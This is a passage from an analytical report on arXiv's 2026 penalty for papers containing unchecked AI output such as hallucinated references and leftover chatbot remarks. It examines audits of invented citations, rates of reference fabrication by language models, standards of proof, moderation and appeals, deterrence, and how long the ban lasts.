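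On this evidence, The Lancet's figure of one paper in 277 considerably underestimates how many biomedical papers are affected. The trend is more reliable than that figure because the team applied the same test every month. The team found a sharp rise from the middle of 2024, as Zhao and colleagues did with a quite different method.

### GPTZero's count at NeurIPS

The best-known cases in computer science come from GPTZero, a company that sells software that detects AI text and checks references. In January 2026 it published a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 hallucinated citations. They report 51 papers containing them in one place and 53 in another, both about 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had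 read each paper.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in a high count. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that by the time GPTZero published these results, another leading conference, ICLR, had hired it to check future submissions. GPTZero's definition is also broad, covering citations to real papers if the listed authors or title contain errors that GPTZero judges a person would be unlikely to make. One entry on the list cites a real paper but leaves out two of its authors and adds another. Zhao and colleagues' method would have counted that reference as real.

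Other entries are hard to excuse because whoever submitted the paper had plainly not read its bibliography. One paper attributed a real article to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited works by "Firstname Lastname and Others".

GPTZero's staff checked every citation on the list by hand, which was clearly necessary because the software raises many false alarms. In a sample of 300 ICLR submissions, it flagged 90 papers, but only 50 contained a hallucinated citation, according to GPTZero (2026). False alarms are common in automated searches. When *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) audited papers on computing education, manual checking reduced 464 candidates to 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

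Some authors on the list responded. Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent machine learning researcher at New York University, acknowledged miscitations, thanked GPTZero, posted an explanation on the conference's review site and notified the organisers. AutoSciDACT, another paper on the list, contained a reference with the wrong title and an identifier that led to unrelated work. Its authors replied that they had meant to cite a real paper with the same first author, but something had gone wrong when they generated the reference.

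The NeurIPS board argued that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might give a chatbot a partial description of a real work and ask for a formatted reference, and the chatbot might invent the missing details. This may well have happened in the AutoSciDACT case. It is less serious than citing research one has never read, but the author still did not check the output.

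Academic audits suggest that GPTZero's figure is not inflated overall. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three language-processing conferences and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025. Naddaf and Quill report that the share of affected papers in that study rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, and that a separate analysis of four other computer science conferences put the share between 2% and 6%. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks before the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

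### How often language models invent references

The audits measure how many invented references authors leave in their papers. To measure how often models invent references, researchers ask the models for citations and look them up.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some prompts asked for recent and influential work and others for foundational work, and Naser repeated each prompt three times. Naser then searched three scholarly databases for the 69,557 citations the models returned. The rates of hallucinated references differed widely.

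| Model | Developer | Share of citations classed as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 56.8% |

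GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor. The two GPT-5 models also gave about half as many citations as most of the others, so some of their advantage may come from stopping when their confidence was low. None of the ten models produced a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one.

These rates are probably too high. Naser scored each match out of 100 and counted a citation as real only if it scored at least 80. In a check of 75 citations from the next band down, 71 were real, as were 8 of 75 from the lowest band. Every model did worse when asked for recent work, which makes sense because recent papers appear less often in training data. But the table's average is 42%, so Naser's overall rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for foundational work cannot come from the same citations. This makes the size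 of the effect less trustworthy than its direction.

Naser tested the ten models, most of them small and cheap, without web search, which makes a large difference. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* is a small comparison of answers about a children's operation. It found that OpenEvidence, an assistant that searches the medical literature, fabricated none of its 47 references, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40, but 34 of those were mentions of clinical guidelines too vague to look up. Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, so these results don't show how often those models fabricate references.

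The rates are far above the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv because most references in research papers do not come straight from a chatbot's memory, and authors catch some of those that do. If a model invents a fifth of the references it gives, for instance, authors would produce arXiv's rate by copying only about 2% of their references from it unchecked. Hallucinated references can therefore become more common even as models improve. If models invent references half as often but authors rely on them three times as much, more invented references will still end up in papers.

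### Which study prompted the ban

Richardson, the research integrity specialist at Northwestern, told Times Higher Education that the ban "undoubtedly follows" from Zhao and colleagues' study. GPTZero, however, wrote in an article titled "GPTZero Research Motivates Major arXiv Ban" that it had "played a major role in motivating this decision".

arXiv has not publicly endorsed either account. Dietterich's thread, which 404 Media quoted at length, mentions no study. The reasons he gave there and to Nature were distrust of unchecked papers and deterrence.

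Richardson's explanation is plausible because Ginsparg took part in the study and its data include 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, so people at arXiv could have known the results well before anyone else. The study's publication is a less likely trigger. The study cites a newspaper article that its authors consulted on 6 May, so the finished version was at most eight days old when Dietterich wrote that the penalties had already been clarified.

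GPTZero's evidence is weaker. It cites press coverage of its NeurIPS count and Cho's public thanks, but quotes nobody from arXiv. Its work did get researchers in machine learning, Dietterich's field, talking about hallucinated references, and that may have made a penalty easier to introduce. But people at arXiv were concerned before any of these audits. Data & Society reported in October 2025, before GPTZero had published anything on ICLR or NeurIPS, that Ginsparg's worries began with a graph of arXiv's rising rejection rate.

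Zhao and colleagues' study may have led to the ban, but they favor a different approach from arXiv's. They object to treating hallucinated references as individual carelessness to be policed one manuscript at a time, because the errors are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. They consider automatic reference checks by publishers and institutions the most promising remedy.

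## What counts as proof that authors did not check

arXiv needs proof about a particular paper to ban an author, and the overall estimates by Zhao and colleagues cannot provide it. Dietterich said the penalty would apply only "to cases of incontrovertible evidence" (Peters, 2026). The examples in his thread were hallucinated references, meta-comments and a note about placeholder data, which do not all prove the same thing.

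### Hallucinated references

According to Naddaf and Quill, Nature's reporters checked the 100 publications that software had ranked as most suspicious. They followed the reference's link or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article), searched the web for the work, and then looked in the archive of the journal cited in the reference. They could not reach a conclusion about 13 of the 100, partly because some references were to regional journals in languages other than English. Failing to find a cited paper is therefore incontrovertible evidence only if the paper would be easy to find if it existed.

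A reference to a nonexistent paper proves only that nobody looked up that entry in the final list. The authors may have pasted in a chatbot's suggestions unread, or they may have read everything they cited and then had a language model tidy the bibliography. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a friend who did the latter. The friend, rushing to meet a deadline, gave an LLM a complete and correct list and asked it to fix the formatting. The LLM added a nonexistent paper, naming the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers.

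Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, found a faulty reference to his own work in an International Dental Journal article after a Google Scholar alert. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as Nature and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the article's authors, told Nature that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all, but had accidentally added a corrupted one during drafting. He said the error did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected the reference in March 2026. If his account is right, the authors checked their sources but did not check the final reference list.

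### Meta-comments

A meta-comment shows that a chatbot wrote the passage and that no author read it properly afterwards. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) lists 500 journal articles and conference papers with signs of undeclared chatbot text, found mainly by searching Google Scholar for typical phrases. Almost a third contained some version of "Certainly, here is". One paper, on lithium metal batteries, began its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal eventually retracted it.

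Sometimes such a phrase belongs in a paper, for instance in a study that quotes chatbots' answers. Glynn read each passage in context and excluded those with this kind of explanation. The other excuse is that the phrase was left in by mistake. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* that Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, argued that papers are long and a copying mistake can end up in the supplementary material of otherwise good work. His argument is fair for an appendix, which perhaps only one author has proofread, but much less persuasive for the battery paper, because its phrase was in the introduction, where any co-author would start reading.

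### Placeholder data

A note about placeholder data is potentially the most damaging of Dietterich's examples, but he did not name a real paper that contained one. The closest published cases involve references. Shmatko and colleagues found an entry in an accepted NeurIPS paper that ended with a web address or preprint number "to be updated", and three in another with preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". Leaving these blanks was careless, but it does not show that the authors invented any results.

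A note about placeholder data doesn't quite prove that either. The author may have entered the real figures and forgotten to delete the note, so the table could still be sound. The experimental records would settle the matter, but only the author has them. Deleting the note but keeping the invented figures is the more dangerous mistake, because it leaves nothing for a moderator to find.

### From one error to the whole paper

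Dietterich reasons that if authors missed an error that any reading would have caught, they did not check what the LLM produced, so nothing in the paper can be trusted. He told Nature that if authors miss such simple things, one has to ask "what else are they not checking for?"

Any reading of a paper would catch a meta-comment or a reference by "Firstname Lastname", but an author has to look up most hallucinated references to catch them. That is very little to ask of someone who is supposed to have read the cited work. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has exposed suspected cases in education journals, says they show authors "throwing in references without reading the work" (Grove, 2026, *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). That is probably the usual explanation, though it does not fit Jessica's friend.

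The inference from one unchecked entry to unchecked output in general is weaker, because authors who leave the bibliography to a chatbot may have checked the derivations and the data themselves. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence on how often they do. They found that by August 2025, 2.2% of references in submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected were hallucinated, which the researchers estimate was 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these papers for other faults. Chris Graf, the research integrity director at Springer Nature, also finds that hallucinated references more often than not reflect wider problems with a paper.

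This makes a hallucinated reference a good warning sign, but not proof that the rest of the paper is bad. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious hidden fault, and such papers are 4.5 times as likely as others to contain a hallucinated reference. A paper with a hallucinated reference would then have a one in three chance of a serious fault (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.9)).

Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argued on X that a referencing mistake is "no big deal" if the discovery is correct, but readers can't always check that it is. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line even if its bibliography is careless, whereas readers of a table of measurements usually have to trust that the authors recorded and copied the numbers properly. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for his work on research integrity, asks why anyone should trust authors to scrutinise their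 data if they can't be bothered to check their references. His question has more force on arXiv than at a journal, where reviewers have at least read the paper.

The purpose of the reference also matters. Jessica regards references as part of a paper's evidence and would treat an invented one as seriously as an invented experimental result. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, take a narrower view and would class non-existent citations as misconduct in reviews and bibliometric studies, where the references are data that directly support the findings. In other papers, a citation may be close to a formality. A commenter on Jessica's post gave the example of health researchers who cite a study of the burden of disease to explain why diseases are bad.

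Dietterich's statement that "we can't trust anything in the paper" is too strong if it means that everything in the paper is probably wrong. Graf says that some authors have documented how an error arose, for example through a translation tool, and have shown that the rest of their work was reliable. The statement is easier to defend as a claim about who has to do the checking. Authors who did not check their paper have lost the benefit of the doubt, and arXiv, which does not review papers, is in no position to check it for them.

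### Borderline cases

Citing a real paper with the wrong year does not fall under the ban, because the reference is not hallucinated. Tay tested 100 references from two academic search tools. All 100 works existed, but 14 references had minor errors, mostly in the year or the journal, and seven more had larger defects.

A wrong DOI is more suspicious, but people mistype those too. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references in total. It fabricated nearly a fifth of them, and 45% of the others contained errors, often in the DOI. Jessica suggests asking whether an average reader could work out in a reasonable time which paper the author meant. Dietterich's thread doesn't include such a test, so it is unclear how arXiv would treat a reference like the Cabanac one, which has a recognisable title but the wrong journal and DOI.

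Researchers routinely copy citations, so a false entry can also come from another source. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons took nearly all of his citations from INSPIRE, a physics database that supplies them ready-made. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied entries in BibTeX, a common reference format, without checking them. This is fairly safe with a well-kept database, but less so with Google Scholar, which has entries for works that do not exist. An author who copies one of those without using an LLM has no LLM output to check, so by Dietterich's wording the ban should not apply. The announced standard does not resolve this case, because a moderator sees the same error a chatbot would have left, which is sufficient proof according to the thread.

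The standard clearly leaves out citations of real papers for claims they do not make. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College and a critic of the ban, considers these much worse than hallucinated references, which he thinks are too obviously wrong to damage the literature. A hallucinated reference is obvious only to someone who looks it up, but Miller is right that a misused source can mislead even a reader who confirms that it exists. Zhao and colleagues believe misused sources are also more common than hallucinated references. To prove that a source was misused, a moderator would have to read the cited paper, and the author could dispute the moderator's interpretation.

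In principle, the ban covers even one hallucinated reference among eighty, because Dietterich set no minimum. Jessica agrees that the number should not matter, but it matters a lot as evidence of whether the authors checked. Tay mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, and nobody could have checked that list and missed so many. A single bad entry might have got in after a careful check. The British Educational Research Association, whose journals screen for such errors, says a paper needs further scrutiny "particularly when those errors are numerous".

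arXiv's stated purpose also fits the book better than the single slip. Sigurðsson answered critics by saying that outsiders do not see the egregious papers arXiv rejects, and that the extra penalty was largely meant to stop "n00bs and bad actors" from trying again and again. Economist Writing Every Day (2026), a blog whose author feared a ban over one overlooked error, reproduced his reply. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, likewise told Times Higher Education that the measure was aimed mainly at paper mills and not at legitimate authors. Yet most of the affected papers that Zhao and colleagues found had only a few bad references. Authors of such papers have to hope that arXiv will be more lenient than its announcement.

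### Why only AI errors?

A false reference that a person made up is outside the announced one-year ban, because there was no LLM output to check. The threshold that Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier is also limited to AI. arXiv can still reject the paper for falsified content or suspend its author under the Code of Conduct. In principle, someone who deliberately invents a source could receive a lighter penalty than someone who failed to notice that a chatbot had invented one, though a moderator would probably assume that a chatbot had produced both.

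Another commenter on Jessica's post saw no difference between the two. This commenter had once made up an article by "Smith, J. & Wesson, P." as a joke, and several people complained that they could not find it. Valeri Kremnev, co-founder of the AI startup sci2sci, supported the ban but asked "why only AI hallucinations, folks?" and wanted arXiv to fight slop in general. Vitomir Kovanovic, an academic critic of the ban, pointed out in a ScienceAlert article that arXiv has no equivalent sanction for promoting discredited theories, using poor evidence or arguing illogically.

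One good reason to treat Kovanovic's examples differently is that specialists can disagree in good faith about whether evidence is poor or a theory discredited, and some unpopular theories turn out to be right. A moderator can decline a bad argument without punishing anyone. Invented references, however, should be treated the same whether a person or an AI made them up, because the reader is equally misled and the proof is the same. arXiv could penalise authors for citing works that do not exist. Moderators would then not need to establish where an entry came from, and the penalty would be consistent with Dietterich's statement that authors are responsible "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

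### Why AI-sounding prose is not enough

Vainker describes the papers he distrusts as polished, verbose, confident and "totally empty of meaning". Even if those traits proved that a chatbot wrote every sentence, that would not be enough to trigger the ban, which does not cover AI-written text that its authors have checked.

A program that detects AI writing gives a probability rather than proof. If people wrote 25,000 of a month's arXiv submissions without AI, a detector that misjudged 1% of them would wrongly flag 250 papers. Minas Karamanis, commenting on the 4gravitons post, warned that false alarms fall most heavily on people who write formally or in a second language, and that junior researchers are the least able to contest them. Another commenter then ran his warning through the detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. Nobody in the discussion established whether the rating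 was correct.

Karamanis would have had no easy way to refute the score, whereas an author accused of citing a non-existent paper can disprove the charge by producing the paper. Nature's reporters found that the cited works were real in 22 of their 100 suspicious publications. The 4gravitons author replied to Karamanis that arXiv seemed to be policing only blatant signs, such as leftover chatbot remarks, and not style. arXiv runs detection software, but Dietterich describes it as a way "to identify papers that need scrutiny", so a moderator still has to find the evidence.

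## How a suspect paper is found, judged and appealed

arXiv can discover unchecked AI output before it posts a paper, when software or a moderator notices something odd, or afterwards, when a reader complains. Dietterich and Sigurðsson have described the main steps in posts and interviews. They have left out much of what an accused author would want to know, including what arXiv tells the authors and when a ban takes effect.

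### Screening before a paper appears

Every submission waits in a queue for a moderator. According to the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, moderators may open the PDF to check if something in the title or abstract looks suspicious, but they do not normally evaluate the full text or the reference list. They are therefore more likely to notice a chatbot's remark in the abstract than an invented reference on page 14.

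arXiv's screening software checks some of what moderators skip, looking for features such as an unusual bibliography, formatting that resembles bullet points or certain characteristics of the authorship. Moderators then examine flagged papers more closely and make the final decision. On X, Dietterich described the method as "a standard LLM detection algorithm". arXiv has not disclosed which program it uses, what score triggers a flag or how often flags are false alarms.

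Ginsparg's experiments give some idea of what such tools measure. In October 2025, Data & Society reported that he was building prototypes to analyse a text's density, its pattern of very common words, the slide-like bullet points that chatbots favour, and traces of machine translation that can reveal pasted paragraphs. He wanted to direct moderators to papers that deserved a closer look, since many people use AI harmlessly, for instance to correct their English. The supplement also mentions bullet points, so arXiv may have adopted some of this work.

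Screening for AI style is a reasonable first pass, because papers with stronger signs of AI writing tend to contain more hallucinated references. But it will miss hallucinated references in a paper whose author wrote every sentence and asked a chatbot only for sources. Looking up the references would catch them, but arXiv's moderation was not designed to do this systematically.

arXiv may not have more capable tools for a while. In an October Nature article relayed by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), Dietterich said arXiv was testing some LLM-based moderation techniques but was far from deploying them. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools. The difficulty is that they take work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

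Volunteer moderators do most of the work. Scientific American reported in 2022 that arXiv had about 200 moderators for roughly 150 subject categories, and that each might deal with up to 30 papers a day. By October 2026 there were nearly 300, according to 澎湃新闻. But Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that month. That is about 140 papers per moderator, compared with about 76 a month in 2021 if arXiv already had 200 moderators then.

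When a moderator looks up forty references, other authors wait longer. In October, the moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day, and nearly 4,000 were waiting to appear. At that pace, October's submissions alone would take six weeks to clear. Dietterich acknowledged in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that good papers could be delayed "for days or weeks".

### Confirmation and appeal

Ha reported that when a moderator finds incontrovertible evidence, the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban. For a hallucinated reference, the chair can repeat the search. This second check should catch obvious mistakes, such as a moderator missing a paper in a small journal. Dietterich chairs computer science, arXiv's largest section.

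arXiv has not published the notice it sends to authors, so it is unknown whether the notice identifies the offending reference, whether every co-author receives it, or whether they can respond before the ban begins. Maruccia wrote that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, but gave no source for the timing. Ha and Nature reported only that authors can appeal. The timing matters to an author with another paper ready to post. If the ban applies during the appeal, a rival could post the same result first, even if the appeal later succeeds.

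arXiv does have a published appeals procedure, but the page that describes it, *Appealing a moderation decision*, covers only papers that moderators have declined or moved to another category. It does not mention suspensions. The author of a declined paper writes to arXiv through its support portal, attaches the paper and explains why moderators should reconsider it. Staff forward the appeal to an appellate moderator, who reviews it along with the original decision. Most appeals take up to two weeks. If the appeal fails, the author receives no detailed feedback and cannot appeal again, though in unusual cases the section chair may review whether moderators followed procedure.

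Dietterich told Nature that moderators would consider appeals against the new penalty, so arXiv may be using this procedure for bans too. The procedure would not suit bans very well, because it asks authors to describe their research and explain how it fits the category, whereas a banned author needs to argue about a particular reference or remark. Procedural complaints also go, as a last resort, to the section chair, who would already have confirmed the evidence in the case. A chair from another section would be more independent.

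An author wrongly accused of inventing a source can easily defend themselves by sending arXiv the source. Appealing would be harder for someone like the friend in Jessica's blog post, whose LLM added a false entry while formatting a correct list. That author would have to admit the error and ask arXiv to believe the explanation. Drafts of the bibliography might support that explanation, but arXiv has not said whether it would consider them or whether a good explanation could shorten the ban.

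### Complaints about papers already posted

If a paper gets past the moderators, readers can report it by filing a Code of Conduct complaint through arXiv's online form. arXiv may withdraw a posted paper that violates its policies, or leave it up and note the concern in the comments field of the paper's record. It has not published how many complaints it receives or how long it takes to deal with them. Dietterich did not say in his thread whether authors can be banned for papers they posted before May 2026.

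One reader's experience suggests that a complaint sent to arXiv's general support address may not start the process that leads to a ban. Tuğrulcan Elmas wrote in the thread that arXiv had responded unhelpfully a few months earlier to a complaint about an AI paper with hallucinated references. Elmas believed the paper was attracting citations by occupying a popular keyword. Dietterich asked whether Elmas had filed a Code of Conduct complaint.

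If a false reference names real people, they are the most likely to notice it, as Cabanac did through a Google Scholar alert. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match the profile of any existing researcher. When every name is invented, a reader has to look up the reference to discover that it is false.

### How much moderators catch

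Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, which contained 1,061,660 references. They estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references in arXiv submissions were in papers that passed moderation.

This is better than it sounds, because moderators reject only a small part of what they receive. The rejected papers had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones. If they contained a share *r* of all the references authors submitted, their share of the hallucinated references would be:

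share of hallucinated references in rejected papers = 4.5*r* / (4.5*r* + 1 − *r*)

For this to equal 21.2%, *r* must be about 5.6%, assuming the study's two figures cover the same period. Moderators therefore stopped nearly four times as many hallucinated references as they would have by rejecting the same amount of material at random.

These figures count references, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many papers with hallucinated references moderators held, rejected or let through. A paper with twenty invented references counts twenty times as much in the estimate as a paper with one. It is probably also easier for moderators to recognise as bad, so the share of affected papers that reached arXiv may have been higher than 78.8%. The study has no separate figures for papers that moderators held for review and then released.

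A moderator who rejects a paper for lacking substantive research also has no reason to read its bibliography, so any false references may go unnoticed. Without that evidence, arXiv cannot ban the author. Before May 2026 this hardly mattered, since the paper did not appear either way. Now a moderator who wants to enforce the ban has to take extra time to check a paper that will be rejected anyway.

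### Bias towards well-connected authors

Justin Angel, who replied to Dietterich's thread, guessed that arXiv would apply the ban selectively, "depending on institutional privilege and personal notoriety", and would silence people without connections. Dietterich agreed that arXiv's process could be biased and added that its moderators might be too. He invited researchers to work with arXiv to study the bias and effectiveness of its operations.

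Angel's guess is plausible because moderation has always depended partly on who the author is. Ginsparg calls it "career review" rather than peer review, because a moderator's quick look works best when the moderator knows the authors and their field. The screening tools may also flag a paper because of who wrote it. In 2022, before the ban, Scientific American reported in a passage excerpted by Slashdot that some researchers found moderation opaque and blamed it for unfair rejections, and that arXiv was struggling to make its moderators more diverse.

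Bias can affect whose references moderators look up much more than what they conclude afterward, because an invented source is as easy to expose in a famous author's paper as in a student's. Suppose 4% of papers by unknown authors and 2% of papers by well-known authors contain a hallucinated reference. If moderators check the references in 20% of the first group's papers and 5% of the second's, they will catch 0.8% of unknown authors' papers and 0.1% of well-known authors'. Even if every ban were justified, unknown authors would face a ban eight times as often while offending only twice as often.

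A list of banned authors made up mostly of newcomers would not prove Angel right, however, because even a fair process would ban many newcomers. Researchers whose papers contain hallucinated references tend to be less experienced than their peers. Moderators' prejudice can't easily explain that gap, because Zhao and colleagues measured it only in papers that arXiv posted. Stricter moderation of newcomers would have removed more of their bad papers and made the gap smaller.

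A better test would compare papers with similar numbers of hallucinated references to see whether arXiv was more likely to hold a paper, or ban its authors, when the authors were little known. arXiv has the necessary records, including the rejected papers it shared with Zhao and colleagues. Readers' complaints may partly offset any bias among moderators, since more people read a well-known author's paper and might check it.

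### Whether rare punishment can deter

Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban on the scale required. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references would appear on arXiv every year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He expects this work to be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursues only a small fraction of the manuscripts. But if arXiv pursues too few, authors will have little reason to start checking their references.

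He is right about the scale. The 900 or more affected papers a month implied by Zhao and colleagues' results add up to about 11,000 a year. arXiv could not investigate all of these with its present volunteers. But deterrence does not require it to, because a ban costs an author far more than checking a bibliography. An author who cares only about time should check if:

chance of punishment × cost of a ban > cost of checking

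Suppose, again as an illustration, that a paper has 40 references and each takes two minutes to look up, so checking them all takes 80 minutes. If a ban does the author as much harm as losing 200 hours of work, checking is worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 80 minutes divided by 200 hours, or about 0.7%.

That chance applies to every unchecked paper, including those with no false references. If one in five unchecked papers contains false references, arXiv would need to punish about 3.3% of those, or one in thirty. With 900 such papers a month, this would mean about 30 cases. If two thirds were in computer science, Dietterich would have to confirm roughly one every working day. This is a lot for a volunteer, but possible, and far less work than judging every case.

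The weakness in this calculation is that authors respond to the risk they believe they face. A doctoral student who has heard of a colleague's ban will probably overestimate that risk, while someone who knows of no bans may assume that arXiv doesn't enforce the rule. Dietterich's thread reached a large audience, but its effect is likely to fade unless authors hear of actual bans.

A paper mill has much less to lose. If it can replace a banned account with five hours' work, checking 40 references by hand is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment exceeds about 27%. If replacing the account takes less than 80 minutes, checking isn't worthwhile even if punishment is certain. The endorsement rule of January 2026 helps by making new accounts harder to obtain. But a mill could also check its references with software and continue to sell fabricated results.

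Abalkina is more optimistic about the ban, and she considers paper mills its main target. Her research has found a rise in preprints submitted to increase citation counts, and she told Times Higher Education that academia has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She also pointed out that legitimate authors can appeal. Her view is more convincing for a mill's customers than for the mill itself. Someone who buys a place on an author list wants the paper under their own name, which is harder to replace than an account. But if a mill is selling citations, it may not matter whose names are on the paper.

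Even if it deters no one, the ban can also help by keeping out people who would otherwise submit repeatedly, which was Sigurðsson's main reason for it. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. In Gault's article, Dietterich likewise said that a relatively small proportion of authors create a disproportionate part of moderators' work. Since October 2026 arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month, so banning one prolific offender for a year can spare moderators up to 24 papers.

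This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. A few prolific authors can produce a large share of the worthless submissions while thousands of others make an occasional referencing mistake. Banning a handful of the prolific authors could make a noticeable difference, but arXiv has to rely on deterrence for the others, and there Richardson's objection remains serious.

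### The unknown number of bans

arXiv has not published how many authors it has banned under the rule, how many have appealed or how many appeals have succeeded. Nor has any disputed case become public. 澎湃新闻 wrote in October that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, in a list of the year's measures that it attributed to Sigurðsson. This may just be a loose description of the May announcement, and the article gives no number or names.

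Submission totals can't fill this gap. Monthly submissions rose from about 30,000 between March and July 2026 to 40,363 in September, so the ban did not stop the growth. But those totals include papers whose references were checked as well as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues' method could show whether the share of hallucinated references fell after May 2026, but their data end nine months before the announcement.

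arXiv has good reason not to name banned authors, since its moderators treat submissions as confidential. It could still publish the number of bans and successful appeals in each section. Authors would then have some idea of the risk they face, and a high rate of successful appeals would be a warning that moderators were finding evidence incontrovertible too easily.

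## The penalty and whether it is proportionate

A banned author cannot submit anything to arXiv for a year. Dietterich and Sigurðsson have described what happens next quite differently. Their statements can be read to mean either that the author can never again submit unreviewed work to arXiv or that this restriction ends after three papers.

### How the second stage ends

Dietterich's thread gave no end date for the peer-review requirement and mentioned no exceptions. Nature also reported no end date, and the technology site Ars Technica called the requirement permanent. If it were, a penalized author could no longer use arXiv to share work before peer review.

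Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a milder account ten weeks later. He said the author can ask for reinstatement when the year is over. "In a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension", arXiv will then ask for work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. After three such submissions, there is typically "no further restraint".

arXiv probably follows Sigurðsson's version, because it is later and more detailed and he is scientific director of the whole repository. It fits Dietterich's post reasonably well, since the post gave no end date for the requirement but did not say it was permanent. The two accounts do conflict on whether every banned author has to go through the second stage. Sigurðsson's is also stricter about how the ban ends, because the author has to apply to return, whereas Dietterich's wording suggests that the ban simply expires. Sigurðsson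 did not say on what grounds arXiv might refuse.

"Typically" also allows exceptions. arXiv's moderation page does not mention the three papers, so an author could not cite a written rule if arXiv asked for a fourth. Neither man said which venues count as reputable. arXiv's moderators can still decline published work, so acceptance at a reputable venue does not guarantee a place on arXiv.

### A ban that began in June 2026

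Suppose arXiv banned a machine learning researcher on 15 June 2026 and will require three peer-reviewed papers. The researcher sends all three to the ICLR conference. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR set a submission deadline of 16 September 2026 and scheduled decisions for 9 December, twelve weeks later. If ICLR keeps the same dates the following year and accepts all three papers at the first attempt, they reach arXiv as follows.

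| Paper | Finished | Earliest date on arXiv | Delay caused by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 September 2026 | 15 June 2027 | 9 months |
| Second | 15 June 2027 | 9 December 2027 | 6 months |
| Third | 16 September 2027 | 9 December 2027 | 12 weeks |

Without the ban, the researcher could have submitted each paper to arXiv the day it was finished, since ICLR allows preprints during review. The first paper is accepted by December 2026, but the researcher must then wait six more months for the ban to end. For the second, the researcher must wait three months for a deadline and twelve weeks for a decision. The restriction typically ends once the researcher has posted the third paper, eighteen months after the ban began.

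This timetable is optimistic. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 (39%) of the 13,763 papers that received a decision for its 2026 meeting. (Its official acceptance rate of 27.4% also counts withdrawn papers and those the organisers rejected for breaking rules.) If each paper had a 39% chance every time, all three would be accepted at the first attempt only about 6% of the time, and a paper would need between two and three attempts on average. Many researchers would therefore still be in the second stage well into 2028.

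A prolific author could complete the second stage much faster. Sigurðsson described the requirement as a number of papers, and nothing he said prevents an author from collecting three acceptances during the year of the ban. Because arXiv now allows two new submissions a month, that author could post two papers in the second half of June 2027 and the third on 1 July, completing the second stage in about two weeks. A mathematician who finishes one paper every January, and waits a year for a journal to accept each, would not post the third until January 2030. The requirement is lightest for people who publish the most, which is odd for a rule meant partly to restrain people who submit too much. It makes more sense if the worst of them cannot get three papers accepted by a reputable journal.

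### What the delay costs

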